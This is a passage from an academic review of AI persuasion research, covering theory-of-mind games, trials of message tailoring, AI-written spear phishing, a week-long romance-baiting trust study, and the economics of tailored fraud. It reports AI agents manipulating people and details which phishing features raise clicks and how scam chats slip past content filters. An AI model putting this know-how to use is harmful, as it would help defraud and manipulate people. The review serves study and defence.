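GPT-5's success is compatible with o3's failure against the bot because the tasks required different things, though some of the difference may also be due to GPT-5 being newer. In the simulated building, characters always go where they are sent and believe only what they have seen. GPT-5 had to work backwards from those rules, but it never had to discover what anyone already believed or wanted. The closest equivalent in MindGames is a shown game against the bot, where o3 also easily outperformed human persuaders. In the hidden games, the persuader has to find out what the target thinks, and o3 was bad at that.

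Neither result proves that a model understands how beliefs cause behaviour. "People believe what they last saw" is close to the shortcut that can solve the Sally test, and a planner can use it without any deeper theory. GPT-5's success also varied more than people's between settings such as a hotel and a military base. Slater and colleagues think this may mean that GPT-5 relies more on associations between words. Whether the model understands beliefs may not matter much to a manipulator, as long as the shortcut works on the target.

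Real situations fall between the two kinds of game, since a persuader often already knows something about the target and can learn more in conversation. Real people can also refuse to go where a planner wants them, unlike the characters in the simulated building. Moore and colleagues predict, but have not tested, that people might still out-persuade models like o3 when the target thinks carefully about each argument, because careful listeners should respond better to arguments that fit their own views.

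OpenAI has since replaced both o3 and GPT-5, so neither result shows the limit of current models. *EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models alongside o3, but on cooperation, not persuasion. Several agents share a simulated house, each knows different things, and they can send only a few messages. On the standard tasks, Gemini Flash succeeded in 42.5% of attempts, Gemini Pro in 39.2%, GPT-5.4 in 17.5% and o3 in 12.5%. Both Gemini models completed tasks more often than they correctly answered questions about what their partners knew (27.5%), so here too the usual gap between answering and acting was missing.

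On the hard tasks, Gemini Pro answered 63.3% of the belief questions correctly but succeeded in only 6.7% of attempts, and no model succeeded in more than 8.3%. However, the researchers had generated these tasks mainly from examples that GPT-5.4 and other current models had already failed, so low scores are unsurprising. The mistakes are more informative than the scores. Agents often waited too long to send a fact that a partner needed. When agents had private goals as well as shared ones, some announced their private goals immediately, which let the others block them, just as a social engineer who did the same would give the pretext away.

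## Whether tailoring makes AI more persuasive

In the last MindGames experiment, o3 persuaded 94% of people when it could see their values and 43% when it couldn't, but that comparison included only 41 games. Other researchers have tested tailoring on hundreds or thousands of people, usually by giving a model some facts about the person it has to persuade. Their main results range from a loss of influence to an 81% rise in the odds of persuading someone, partly because the studies compared different things.

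### The evidence for a large effect

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 participants debate in writing with either another person or GPT-4, on topics such as whether the penny should stay in circulation. In half of the conditions, the opponent also received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation, according to the team's 2024 working paper, *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*. Participants rated their agreement with a proposition from 1 to 5, argued for an assigned side for about ten minutes, and rated it again.

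When GPT-4 had the personal data, the odds of participants agreeing more with their opponent after the debate were 81.2% higher (95% CI 26.0% to 160.7%). The paper's other figure, that GPT-4 was more persuasive 64.4% of the time when ties are excluded, is the same result expressed as a probability, since odds of 1.812 to 1 equal a probability of 1.812 ÷ 2.812.

Both figures compare a model that had data with a human who had none, so neither measures the effect of tailoring alone. The paper originally reported that the difference between GPT-4 with and without the data was also significant (P = 0.04). In September 2026, Salvi and colleagues published an *Author Correction* for a calculation error. By the corrected estimate, the data raised the odds by 48.7%, with an interval from 2.9% lower to 127.6% higher (P = 0.07).

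The headline odds ratio of 1.81 is roughly the product of two factors, 1.49 for the data and 1.22 for replacing a human with GPT-4. The estimated effect of the data is larger than that of the model, but the study was too small to establish that the data had any effect. In the working paper, Salvi and colleagues also found that human debaters did no better when they had the same facts about their opponents.

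*The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) reports seven small studies, with 1,788 participants in total, of messages tailored to personality and moral values instead of age or party. ChatGPT wrote the messages, which were advertisements and political appeals. In the first study, 120 people compared an iPhone advertisement written for extraverts with one written for introverts, and did the same for other traits. They tended to prefer the version that matched their own extraversion, openness or conscientiousness, but not their agreeableness. A repeat with 471 people found the same pattern with smaller effects. Telling people that an AI had written the advertisements for particular personalities made no detectable difference.

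Most of these studies compared a matched message with a mismatched one. This exaggerates the benefit of tailoring if the mismatched message does worse than an ordinary one, as an advertisement written for quiet people might with someone who loves parties. Only the last study, with 297 people, used ordinary advertisements for comparison. Matz and colleagues conclude from the whole series that personalised messages have significantly more influence.

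The studies mostly measured influence by ratings. In two of them, people also said what they would pay or donate after seeing several messages each. When the advertisement was aimed at extraverts, people said they would pay about $33 more for an iPhone for each extra standard deviation of extraversion. But when each person saw only one message per topic, as they might in ordinary life, they rated matching messages as more effective but did not offer significantly more money. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* also relies on ratings, which don't show whether an advertisement changed anyone's vote. It measured how well real political advertisements from Facebook suited people who are open to new experiences, and found that the match predicted how persuasive readers thought the advertisements were.

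### The evidence for a small effect

According to the survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) gave GPT-4 up to nine facts about each reader and measured changes in political opinion. The tailored messages were no more effective on average than a well-written generic one.

Teeny and Matz, two of the researchers behind the personality studies, replied in the same journal later that year. *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) summarises their argument that tailoring a message to a trait shouldn't help if the person gives that trait little weight. A woman who rarely thinks of herself as a 45-year-old graduate has no particular reason to be moved by a message for 45-year-old graduates. Teeny and Matz therefore want researchers to test richer characteristics, such as personality and moral values, and to ask when tailoring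 works instead of whether it does.

The survey reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. It reasons that a writer with personal data can do everything a writer without it can do, and more, so the useful questions are which kind of tailoring works best and by how much. This is true of an ideal writer, but a real model can use the data badly, and anyone assessing the risk needs to know what real models do. The argument also risks becoming impossible to refute if every failure can be blamed on choosing the wrong trait. Matching on psychological traits has failed too. In the studies by Matz and colleagues, it never worked for agreeableness or for two of the five moral values.

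*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports by far the largest trials, with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100, talked with a model that argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. The conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes.

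The researchers tried three kinds of tailoring. In the simplest, the model's instructions included the person's initial rating and written explanation of it. In the second, they trained models on conversations that came with this information and with facts such as age, party and trust in AI. In the third, a separate model with the same information chose the most promising of at least 12 draft replies. Overall, tailoring added 0.43 percentage points (95% interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method added more than 1 point in any of the studies. By comparison, telling the model to provide plenty of facts and evidence added 2.29 points to the effect of simply telling it to be persuasive.

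Even the simplest method gave the model the person's view on the issue and their reasons for it, which is the information a perspective-taker would most want, so it is hard to attribute this result to shallow data.

Two of the other instructions asked for perspective-taking more directly. One told the model to draw out the person's views before arguing (deep canvassing), and the other told it to connect the position to the audience's moral values. Both made the model significantly less persuasive than the plain instruction did. Models may be bad at these techniques, or asking questions may have left fewer turns for making arguments, since conversations lasted at most ten turns.

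Lin and colleagues (2025) show how a study without an untailored group can mislead. In three experiments, as Yazan and colleagues recount, chatbots argued with voters using political preferences the voters had supplied, and a later analysis identified personalisation as the most effective strategy. A fourth experiment added a group that received untailored answers, and the difference between the tailored and untailored groups was not significant. In Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), GPT-4 answered people's own reasons for believing a conspiracy theory and reduced their belief by about a fifth for at least two months. That study also had no untailored group, so nobody can tell how much the personalisation contributed.

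Tailoring alone isn't enough to make AI-written text persuasive. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 835 Americans, some of whom read political texts that GPT-4 had written from their individual profiles. These texts changed opinions no more than a neutral text did. The trial didn't include untailored GPT-4 texts, so it can't show whether using the profiles made the texts slightly more persuasive, made them less persuasive or had no effect.

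### A trial in which tailoring backfired

Yazan and colleagues ran their own trial, published in May 2026, in which 407 people in the UK read about a fictional city planning a flood barrier. Experts had recommended setting money aside for the project's risks. Participants said whether they approved of this budget and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100. They then talked to a GPT-5.4 assistant that argued the experts had exaggerated. Some participants got explanations based on their work, studies or hobbies, and some got a warm tone with praise and emojis. The table shows how far confidence in the experts fell on average.

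| Assistant's tone | Untailored | Tailored to the person's background |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 11.5 points | 4.4 points |
| Warm | 4.0 points | 8.2 points |

The neutral, untailored assistant persuaded people most. Adding either tailoring or warmth alone reduced its effect by more than seven points, though the confidence intervals run from about 1 to 14 points. The difference between the neutral, untailored assistant and the warm, tailored one could easily be chance. The four versions did not detectably differ, however, in how often people changed their decisions. Between 54% and 60% of the people who had approved the budget rejected it after the conversation.

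This tailoring was rather clumsy. The assistant announced that it would explain things in terms of the person's background, then drew analogies from it. It used the same arguments with everyone and didn't know what the person had decided. Yazan and colleagues suggest that the announcement may have revealed an intent to persuade, and that the analogies may have diluted the arguments, since they added about 21 words per answer but no information about the budget. The trial shows that mentioning someone's job can backfire, but it provides little evidence about whether understanding the person helps.

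### The rival explanation: how much the model says

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, instead attribute models' persuasiveness to the amount of information they provide. In their first experiment, AI models and human persuaders argued by text for the same ten British policy positions. The models shifted opinions 8.2 points further than ordinary crowd workers and 5.6 points further than the best performers from a persuasion tournament. They also beat 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, by 4.6 points. The debaters had chosen the issues, done about eight hours of paid research and competed for a top prize of £1,000.

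Forty-three debaters returned for two four-hour coaching sessions. They could practise against the model, check how far they had moved the other person in each of their earlier conversations, and see what the model would have said at any point. Afterwards they made 54% more factual claims per conversation, but they still trailed the model by 4.1 points.

The researchers also tested the AI with shorter, slower messages. It normally wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, but here they held it to about 55 words and a delay of about 92 seconds, close to the debaters' pace. Its estimated lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points (95% interval −1.7 to 1.6).

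The slowed AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 37 at full speed. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how far opinions moved. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers found no significant difference between AI and human persuaders. The number of accurate claims was a weaker predictor of persuasion (75%), and the people being persuaded could barely tell when a persuader was inaccurate. In the 2025 trials, Hackenburg and colleagues had found that telling one version of GPT-4o to give facts made it more persuasive but cut its share of accurate claims from 78% to 62%. They also found that telling one model to make things up did not make it more persuasive.

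None of this requires the persuader to understand the other person, and the human data are consistent with this. The human persuaders reported relying more on stories, the other person's values, or questions and listening than on facts in 71% of their conversations, but these conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-based ones.

This explanation isn't conclusive, however, because slowing the AI down changed several things at once. Short messages leave less room both for claims and for responding to what the other person has said. People rated the slowed AI about 12 points lower on the strength of its arguments and on how much they had learned, but also about 7 points lower on how well understood they felt. Nobody varied the number of claims while keeping everything else the same.

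Hackenburg and colleagues also point out that making more claims might work by making each person more likely to hear the argument that suits them best. If so, making more claims is a substitute for perspective-taking. Suppose that each claim has a 5% chance of persuading a particular person, and that understanding that person can raise this to 10%. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one of *n* claims succeeds is 1 − 0.95ⁿ without that understanding and 1 − 0.90ⁿ with it.

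| Claims in the conversation | Chance of success without insight | Chance of success with insight | Gain from insight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 46% | 72% | 26 points |
| 37 | 85% | 98% | 13 points |

The percentages are invented, but they illustrate how understanding someone can help a persuader less when a message has room for every approach. They also suggest that tailoring should matter more when a message has to be short.

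Persuading by volume may also count as manipulation. Arguments and evidence normally engage a person's reasoning, but a flood of claims could overwhelm it. Hackenburg and colleagues reasoned that if this were happening, the resulting opinions should fade faster because people had formed them without much thought. But relative to their initial size, the AI's effects lasted at least as well as those of the human persuaders.

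### Donations, and what remained after some months

The last of Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 experiments measured donations instead of opinions. Claude Opus 4.6 competed with 18 canvassers from a British fundraising firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children. After a text conversation, participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a conversation about something else, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the model raised it by 21.3 pence. The researchers instructed the model to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves, but did not ask it to work out what kind of donor it was talking to.

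The people who talked to the model also rated it as more empathetic than the canvassers, although its instructions were about facts. Canvassers usually work in person, so typing may have put them at a disadvantage. The sums were also tiny, and someone who gives away 20 pence of an unexpected bonus may be less willing to give away £20 of their own money.

Most of the effect on opinions faded. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations, the AI's effect among those who answered had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, participants received another £1, and neither the model nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much participants gave. This decay matters a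 lot for an election campaign that starts early, but much less for fraud, where the target may pay within the hour.

### Why the studies disagree

In *Annie, Are You Okay?*, Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026) found a much larger effect of tailoring than the political trials did. They asked 240 American investors to rank three anonymised drug companies as long-term investments. Each investor then discussed the companies with GPT-5.4, which argued for a ranking the researchers had fixed in advance. After the discussion, the investor ranked the companies again. In the tailored versions, the model connected its arguments to the investor's values and to circumstances such as age, income, occupation and household. The recommendation, the evidence and the order of the arguments stayed the same.

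With this tailoring, 59.2% of investors changed their ranking, compared with 35.0% without it. Investors in the tailored group did not rate the AI as more correct or trustworthy, but they said it had influenced them more. Some of the extra changes were not towards the AI's ranking. On a scale where the largest possible change is 4, tailoring increased the average change in rankings by 0.70, but the average movement towards the AI's ranking by only 0.50. It also had no detectable effect on how likely people said they were to invest in each company. The researchers had chosen three companies that were about equally attractive, and nobody's money was at stake, so a small influence may have been enough to change the order.

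Tailoring had the opposite effect in the flood-barrier trial, which used the same model and also mentioned people's occupations while keeping the arguments constant. A likely reason is that the investors' circumstances mattered to their choice. Someone close to retirement has reason to prefer a steadier company, so a model that points this out is making a relevant argument. A liking for gardening has no bearing on how much a fictional city should set aside for flood barriers. This supports part of Teeny and Matz's case, but because age and income are superficial traits, it suggests that a trait has to be relevant to the decision rather than psychologically deep.

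None of these trials shows a larger benefit from knowing what a person believes about the choice itself. In their 2025 trials, Hackenburg and colleagues gave models this information and found gains of less than a point. Rahman and colleagues gave every version of the AI the investor's initial ranking and reasons, so their 24-point difference shows only the benefit of adding the investor's circumstances and values.

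Opinions being harder to change than decisions doesn't fully explain the disagreement either, because in the flood-barrier trial tailoring changed people's confidence but not their decisions. In the stock trial, by contrast, it changed the ranking but not the stated likelihood of investing. Whether a small shift in attitude changes a decision depends on how close the decision was. Someone torn between two companies may switch after one good argument, while someone who firmly supports the death penalty can become two points less sure and still vote the same way.

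Knowing the reader in advance should also help more with a single message than in a conversation, where the persuader can adjust to each reply. In the 2025 trials, a conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message. Hackenburg and Margetts tested single messages and still found no benefit from tailoring, but they gave GPT-4 mainly demographic and political facts. None of these trials tested what would be the most favourable case for tailoring, a short message from someone who knows exactly what the reader believes and fears about the issue.

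Finally, nearly all of this research is about persuasion by strangers. Hackenburg and colleagues note that text messages between friends can be unusually effective, and that their AI's advantage may not hold over persuaders whom people already know and trust. In the Indiana phishing experiment, using a friend's name helped the attacker more than using a profile helped the persuader in any of these trials. A chatbot that someone has used for a year could have some of the trust given to a friend, as well as a detailed model of the user. The longest relevant trial lasted five days, and users initially put less trust in advice from chatbots that seemed to know them. We can't assume either that this reluctance lasts or that it turns into trust.

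### What the untailored model learns anyway

A model without a profile can still read what the other person writes. If a man says he opposes a wind farm because it will kill birds, the AI will answer him about birds whether or not it has his profile. The untailored groups in these trials may therefore already include a good deal of perspective-taking.

| Trial | What tailoring added | What the untailored AI had anyway | Effect of tailoring |
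|---|---|---|---|
| Salvi and colleagues | Six demographic and political facts | The person's arguments in the debate | Odds up 48.7%, not significant |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | Initial opinion and reasons, sometimes with demographics | Whatever the person said, over about seven turns | +0.43 points |
| Yazan and colleagues | Work, studies or hobbies | The person's questions, many from a supplied list | About 7 points less persuasive in a neutral tone |
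| Rahman and colleagues | Circumstances and values | Initial ranking, reasons and replies | 59.2% changed their ranking, up from 35.0% |

These trials therefore measure what a profile adds to a conversation. The 0.43 points in particular do not measure the total value of understanding someone. People in those conversations could tell the model what they thought and why, which was much of what the tailored version had received in advance. If they usually did, the two versions would have ended up with nearly the same information, and the difference between them should be small.

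In the 2025 trials, conversations were more persuasive than single messages by 2.9 points for GPT-4o and 3.6 points for GPT-4.5. Adapting to the other person could explain some of this difference, but the conversations also took longer and had room for more claims. Unless some other feature of conversation made the models less persuasive, adaptation contributed at most about three or four points. That upper limit is several times the measured benefit of tailoring.

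There is also evidence that a persuader can do well with hardly any adaptation. The plain assistant in the flood-barrier trial used a fixed set of arguments and didn't know what people had decided, but 41 of the 68 people who had first approved the budget changed their minds after talking to it. Some might have done so without the conversation, and the trial had no comparison group that simply reconsidered. But across the whole trial, only 11 of the 116 people who had first rejected the budget switched to approving it.

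## Tailored phishing and scams that build trust

Unlike participants in the persuasion trials, a fraud victim often doesn't have to change their mind about anything. An accounts clerk already believes that her company should pay its suppliers, so an attacker only has to convince her that one invoice is real. In January 2024, a finance employee in Hong Kong transferred about HK$200 million after a video conference with deepfakes (AI-generated imitations) of colleagues. *Synthetic Trust Attacks* (Ashraf, 2026) uses this case to argue that fraud succeeds by making a request look credible and leaving the victim little time to check it. This is a practitioner's framework that Ashraf has applied to only one case, but it is useful to distinguish making a request credible from changing someone's mind.

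Personal details serve a different purpose in fraud than in political persuasion. In a political message, they help the writer choose an argument that will appeal to the reader, and a wrong guess about the reader's hobbies does little harm. In a fraudulent message, they are evidence about who sent it. Suppose that 60% of genuine work emails mention the reader's current project, but only 5% of fraudulent ones do. A correct mention then multiplies the odds that an email is genuine by 12. Suppose also that 1% of genuine emails get the reader's job wrong, compared with 20% of fraudulent ones. Such a mistake divides the odds by 20. These percentages are invented, but they show how a wrong detail can reduce an email's credibility more than a right one increases it.

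### Details that fit and details that don't

Francia and colleagues asked 180 American workers for their name, employer, job title and duties, a coworker's first name and a project they shared. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, then wrote eight phishing emails for each person, two at each of four levels of detail. Participants knew the emails were simulated. They rated how convincing each one was from 0 to 100 and chose whether they would open the link, investigate, delete the email or report it. The study collected 1,436 valid ratings.

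| What the model knew | Average convincingness | Said they would click |
|---|---|---|
| Employer | 56.6 | 31.9% |
| Also name and job title | 59.5 | 36.4% |
| Also duties | 60.7 | 36.3% |
| Also a coworker and a shared project | 64.3 | 43.0% |

When the researchers fitted a steady trend to these results, each level added 2.40 points of convincingness and raised the odds that someone would say they'd click by 28%. The highest level is three steps above the lowest, so the odds roughly double between them (1.28³ ≈ 2.1). If someone has a 20% chance of saying they'd click at the lowest level, their odds rise from 0.25 to about 0.52 at the highest, which is a 34% chance.

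That calculation applies to one person. Across the whole group, the odds of clicking rose by only about 61%, because extra detail changes little for people who would click on nearly everything or nearly nothing.

Despite the steady trend, only the highest level clearly differed from the lowest in clicks, and telling the model someone's duties as well as their name and title made no difference. Adding the coworker seems to have helped. In 300 of the 358 emails at the highest level, a named sender mentioned the coworker, and people said they would click on 47.3% of these. The published percentages imply that they would click on only about 12 of the other 58, or 21%, a lower rate than for emails that mentioned only the employer. GPT-4o chose the senders, so this comparison isn't randomised, and 58 is a small number. But it fits the SpearSim result, in which the attacker's assumed identity mattered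 more than the number of facts.

The participants' explanations show how details can backfire. About two-thirds of their comments on personal relevance counted in an email's favour and a third against it. One person received a request about lesson plans but doesn't use them, and another was told about an events team that their workplace doesn't have. Correct details can also arrive through the wrong channel. Of 62 comments on the means of communication, 58 were negative, often because participants expected a real colleague to phone or use Microsoft Teams.

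Francia and colleagues conclude that personal details are effective when they fit the recipient's work, and that adding more of them isn't enough. To make the details fit, an attacker has to know what the recipient expects from colleagues, which isn't listed in a staff directory. Knowing this is closer to perspective-taking than knowing a job title is.

Extra detail also affected the people who weren't fooled. Among the answers other than clicking, the share for reporting the email fell from 37% at the lowest level of detail to 28% at the highest, while the share for just deleting it rose from 14% to 20%. If people behave this way at work, companies would receive fewer warnings about the most carefully targeted attacks.

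All of these figures describe what respondents said they would do. Nearly a third of the answers to the least detailed emails were "open the link", although all the respondents knew the emails were simulated phishing, so the percentages are weak evidence of how people would act in a real inbox. The survey also included no genuine emails, so it can't show whether extra detail makes phishing harder to distinguish from ordinary work email.

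### What people clicked on

In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) sent harmless phishing emails to 7,741 employees of a German university as part of its compulsory security training. Language models used public information from the web to write an individual email to each of 3,310 employees, and 10.0% of them clicked on the link. The click rate was 3.7% for an untailored email written by AI and 4.1% for an untailored one written by a person.

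Tailored emails had nearly three times the click rate of untailored ones, but the two kinds of email went mostly to different kinds of people. The researchers could tailor emails only for employees with public information, and most of the untailored emails went to employees without any, some of whom may rarely use their university address. The researchers also sent untailored emails to a few hundred randomly chosen people who did have public information, which allows a fairer comparison. The table gives clicks as a share of delivered emails.

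| Public information about the recipient | Tailored AI email | Untailored AI email |
|---|---|---|
| Least | 12.7% of 1,073 | 7.6% of 92 |
| Medium | 12.1% of 1,062 | 7.2% of 83 |
| Most | 6.3% of 1,042 | 5.6% of 89 |
| All three groups | 10.4% of 3,177 | 6.8% of 264 |
| None | not sent | 3.2% of 1,471 |

Among comparable people, tailoring raised the click rate by about half instead of tripling it. The evidence is also weaker than the headline suggests, because only 18 people in the smaller group clicked. If tailoring had no effect, a difference this large would arise by chance about 6% of the time, according to the kind of test the researchers use for their main results.

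The emails also differed in subject. Everyone in the untailored AI group received the same invitation to a survey about the university's communication, while the tailored emails offered things like conferences and research collaborations. A more attractive standard email might have narrowed the gap.

Having more data about someone didn't make the attack work better. For the people with the most public information, tailoring added less than one percentage point. Czybik and colleagues think that the models paraphrased long profiles more loosely and drifted from the facts. Their measurements support this only modestly, since the typical share of a profile's words that reached the email was 0.17 for the longest profiles and 0.18 for the others. Alternatively, well-known academics may receive more unsolicited invitations and distrust them.

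A human writer did much better than the models. A senior researcher with expertise in phishing wrote to 100 randomly chosen people using the same kind of public information as the models, with five minutes for research and two for writing. Of the 99 people whose emails arrived, 24 clicked (24%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 17% to 34%). This result comes closer to separating an attacker's skill from the attacker's information, which SpearSim could not do. The researcher may have been better at imagining what each recipient would find plausible, or may just have written better emails. The models were small enough for the team to run on its own hardware, so stronger models might match the researcher.

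BIFOLD's *AI Goes Phishing*, a summary from the researchers' institute, argues that the true effect of tailoring is probably larger, because the models were simple and the employees had received training and a warning. The point about the models is reasonable, but a warning should reduce clicks on every kind of phishing email, so it did not necessarily hide any of the benefit of tailoring.

### An older result and a misleading control group

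Before this experiment, the main evidence came from *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024), which divided 101 people, mostly from universities, into four groups. Of those who received AI emails tailored to them individually, 54% clicked on the link, or 56% when a person could correct the emails first. The click rate was also 54% for an email written by human experts, and 12% for the control email. The journal version, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (2026), reports the same rates.

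The rise from 12% to 54% may not be due to tailoring, because the control email was adapted from ordinary spam and so also differed from the AI emails in quality and subject. The experiment had no group that received untailored emails from the same AI.

The experts' email is more informative. Everyone in that group received the same invitation to join a research project, which the experts had designed to suit students and researchers in any field. It drew as high a click rate as the emails that the AI had based on each person's work. Yet among people who explained their reaction, about 40% in the AI groups said that the personal details made them trust the email, compared with about 20% in the expert group. With about 25 people per group, the result is compatible with a true click rate anywhere from 35% to 72%, so the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit from tailoring.

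Models can also write effective phishing emails without tailoring them to individuals. *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024) compared AI-written and human-written lateral phishing emails, which appear to come from inside the organisation, in a field study at a university. The AI emails were about as effective as the human ones, and more effective in one scenario. Czybik and colleagues report that the study had 9,129 recipients and note that these emails were not adapted to individual users.

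### Emails built from social-media posts

*Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh, 2026) used richer personal material, taken from posts on 200 public Instagram accounts. Five language models, all now old, used the posts to write 17,916 phishing emails. The researchers didn't send any of them. Instead, 70 people recruited online rated either a few of these emails or a few real phishing emails from an industry database. Everyone also rated some legitimate emails.

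On a suspiciousness scale from 1 to 5, the AI emails scored 2.75 and the real phishing emails 4.44. The people who saw the AI emails found them slightly less suspicious than the genuine ones, which scored 3.11. A possible reason is that the genuine emails came from the archive of Enron, an energy company that collapsed in 2001, and outsiders may well find its old work emails odd.

This comparison can't separate the effect of tailoring from that of good writing, because it included no untailored AI emails. The researchers credit the social-media context more than the models' fluency. When they had other models score the emails, the AI emails led most in personalisation and sender credibility. But they also had a large lead in natural language, at nearly 100% against 51%, so fluency alone could account for much of the difference in suspicion.

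The raters also weren't the emails' intended targets, so they couldn't tell whether the details were true, and most weren't. An email typically used only one or two facts from the target's posts, and the models made up most of the other names in it. The real target could have noticed the made-up details, much as Francia's participants noticed the lesson plans.

### A week of conversation

A single email gives a fraudster one chance to look credible, but in romance baiting the fraudster spends weeks gaining someone's trust through friendship or romance before steering them towards a fake investment. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) tested whether an AI could build that kind of trust.

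Volunteers exchanged text messages with two partners for a week, spending at least 15 minutes a day on each. They thought both were people, but one was an AI agent built mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older Anthropic model. The human partners were university staff with six hours of training. The human and AI partners followed the same general plan for building trust, and the conversations remained platonic. Of the 32 volunteers who enrolled, 22 finished.

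At the end of the week, participants reported more trust overall in the AI partner than in the human partner (p = 0.007). The difference was clearest for emotional trust (p = 0.004), while the difference in how reliable the partners seemed could be due to chance (p = 0.076). On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. The AI succeeded with 46% of participants and the humans with 18%.

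These percentages mean that 10 of the 22 participants agreed to the AI's request and 4 agreed to the human's. Everyone talked to both partners, so the strength of the result depends on how many people agreed to both requests, which Gressel and colleagues don't report. A standard test gives p = 0.03 if all four who agreed to the human's request also agreed to the AI's, and p = 0.18 if none did. The requests also differed. The AI recommended a productivity app and the human a puzzle game, and some people may have had more use for the productivity app.

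Ashraf cites the same percentages as direct evidence that AI already outperforms human operators at gaining people's trust and compliance. But the human operators in this study took part as one of their normal work duties, and had neither a scammer's experience nor incentive to succeed.

### Understanding, warmth or constant attention

The AI might have won because it understood the participants better. It kept daily summaries of each conversation, which could have helped, and one participant said that it made them feel "heard and understood". But that feeling doesn't show that the AI understood them, and nobody measured how accurately either partner could predict what a participant thought or wanted.

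Some evidence contradicts this explanation. The AI sometimes forgot a participant's name or introduced itself a second time, and people readily accepted its excuses, so they probably weren't relying on it to remember them accurately. In Google DeepMind's five-day trial, people also felt no closer to a chatbot that remembered them than to one that didn't.

Warmth fits the results better, since participants described the AI as positive, caring and interested in everything they had to say, and the gap was clearest on the emotional measures. Warmth wouldn't require a good user model, because an AI can be warm to everyone in much the same way.

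Constant attention could also explain the gap. The agent answered within minutes and restarted lapsed conversations, and participants sent it 70% to 80% of all their messages. The attention might have built the extra trust, or participants might have written to the agent more because they already liked it. The human partners had set aside time for the study, but one person can't give everyone that much attention all day. The experiment changed all of these things at once, so it shows that an AI can build useful trust in a week, but not that it does so through perspective-taking.

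Such conversations are also hard to detect because they are friendly. Gressel and colleagues ran three companies' content filters on 250 artificial week-long conversations from the trust-building stages of a scam. OpenAI's filter flagged 18.8% of them, and Google's and Meta's each flagged 2% or less. Every flag was a false alarm, such as an affectionate joke flagged as harassment. Meta's filter had caught 97.6% of tax scams, which contain open threats, but the early stages of romance baiting may contain no harmful messages.

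### Why cheap tailoring matters even if it gains little

So far, the evidence suggests that tailoring an email helps somewhat, and less than the headline figures imply. A small benefit could still matter if it costs almost nothing. A criminal gains from tailoring a message when

extra chance of success × amount the victim would lose > cost of tailoring.

In an invented population of 10,000 people, an untailored message costs almost nothing and succeeds with 1%, while a tailored one succeeds with 1.5%. Tailoring a message costs $10 by hand or $0.05 with a model.

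| Loss if the fraud succeeds | Number of people | Expected gain from tailoring | Worth $10? | Worth $0.05? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | 200 | $25 | Yes | Yes |
| $1,000 | 1,800 | $5 | No | Yes |
| $200 | 8,000 | $1 | No | Yes |

When people do the tailoring, it is profitable only for the 200 richest targets. The criminal can expect 3 victims among them and 98 among everyone else, for a total of 101. With a model, it is profitable to tailor every message, and the expected total rises to 150. The tailored messages are no more effective than before, so the increase comes entirely from people who were previously not worth the $10 of labor needed to tailor a message.

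The measured costs are consistent with this. *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023) put the cost of an ordinary AI phishing email at $0.25 and a fully automated tailored one at $0.34. Czybik and colleagues later spent about $120 on 4,010 tailored emails, or $0.03 each. Heiding and colleagues needed about 34 minutes to research one person and write to them by hand, while the AI did the same work for about $0.04.

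Heiding and colleagues also estimated profits. They assumed a gain of $136 per successful fraud and used conversion rates from ordinary online marketing (median 2.35%) for the share of clicks that lead to money. After subtracting what the attacker could have earned in an average American job, they estimated that AI phishing makes $66 an hour and phishing by human experts loses $31. Developing the AI system would cost about $16,000, which an attacker in a low-wage country would recover after targeting about 2,900 to 54,000 people, depending on how many clicks lead to money.

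This comparison exaggerates the advantage of tailoring because it counts half an hour of expert time for every recipient. In the experiment, one expert email served the whole group of about 25. Spreading the half hour over 25 people turns the experts' loss into a profit of about $52 an hour, not far below the AI's $66. Heiding and colleagues reply that one message is unlikely to suit a larger and more varied group. That is plausible, but the economic case then depends on how well generic messages work in groups that the experiment didn't include.

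The cost argument also assumes that the message is the expensive part of a scam. If a person has to deal with every victim after the click, cheap messages will soon produce more replies than the criminals can handle. Tailoring may also become less effective as it spreads. In the example at the start of this section, mentioning the right project multiplied the odds that an email was genuine by 12, because fraudsters rarely knew about it. If fraudulent emails mentioned the project as often as genuine ones, the mention would no longer be evidence that an email was genuine, though readers would go on trusting it until they realised this.

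### What criminals have been doing

Gressel and colleagues also interviewed 145 people who had worked in romance-baiting operations in Southeast Asia, most of them trafficking victims forced to work there. All 34 of those interviewed from late 2024 into 2025 said they had used ChatGPT every day. They routinely used it to translate, make messages sound more natural and draft replies from the conversation so far. Only drafting replies draws on anything like a user model. The researchers found many interviewees through charities and survivor networks, so the sample may not represent the whole industry.

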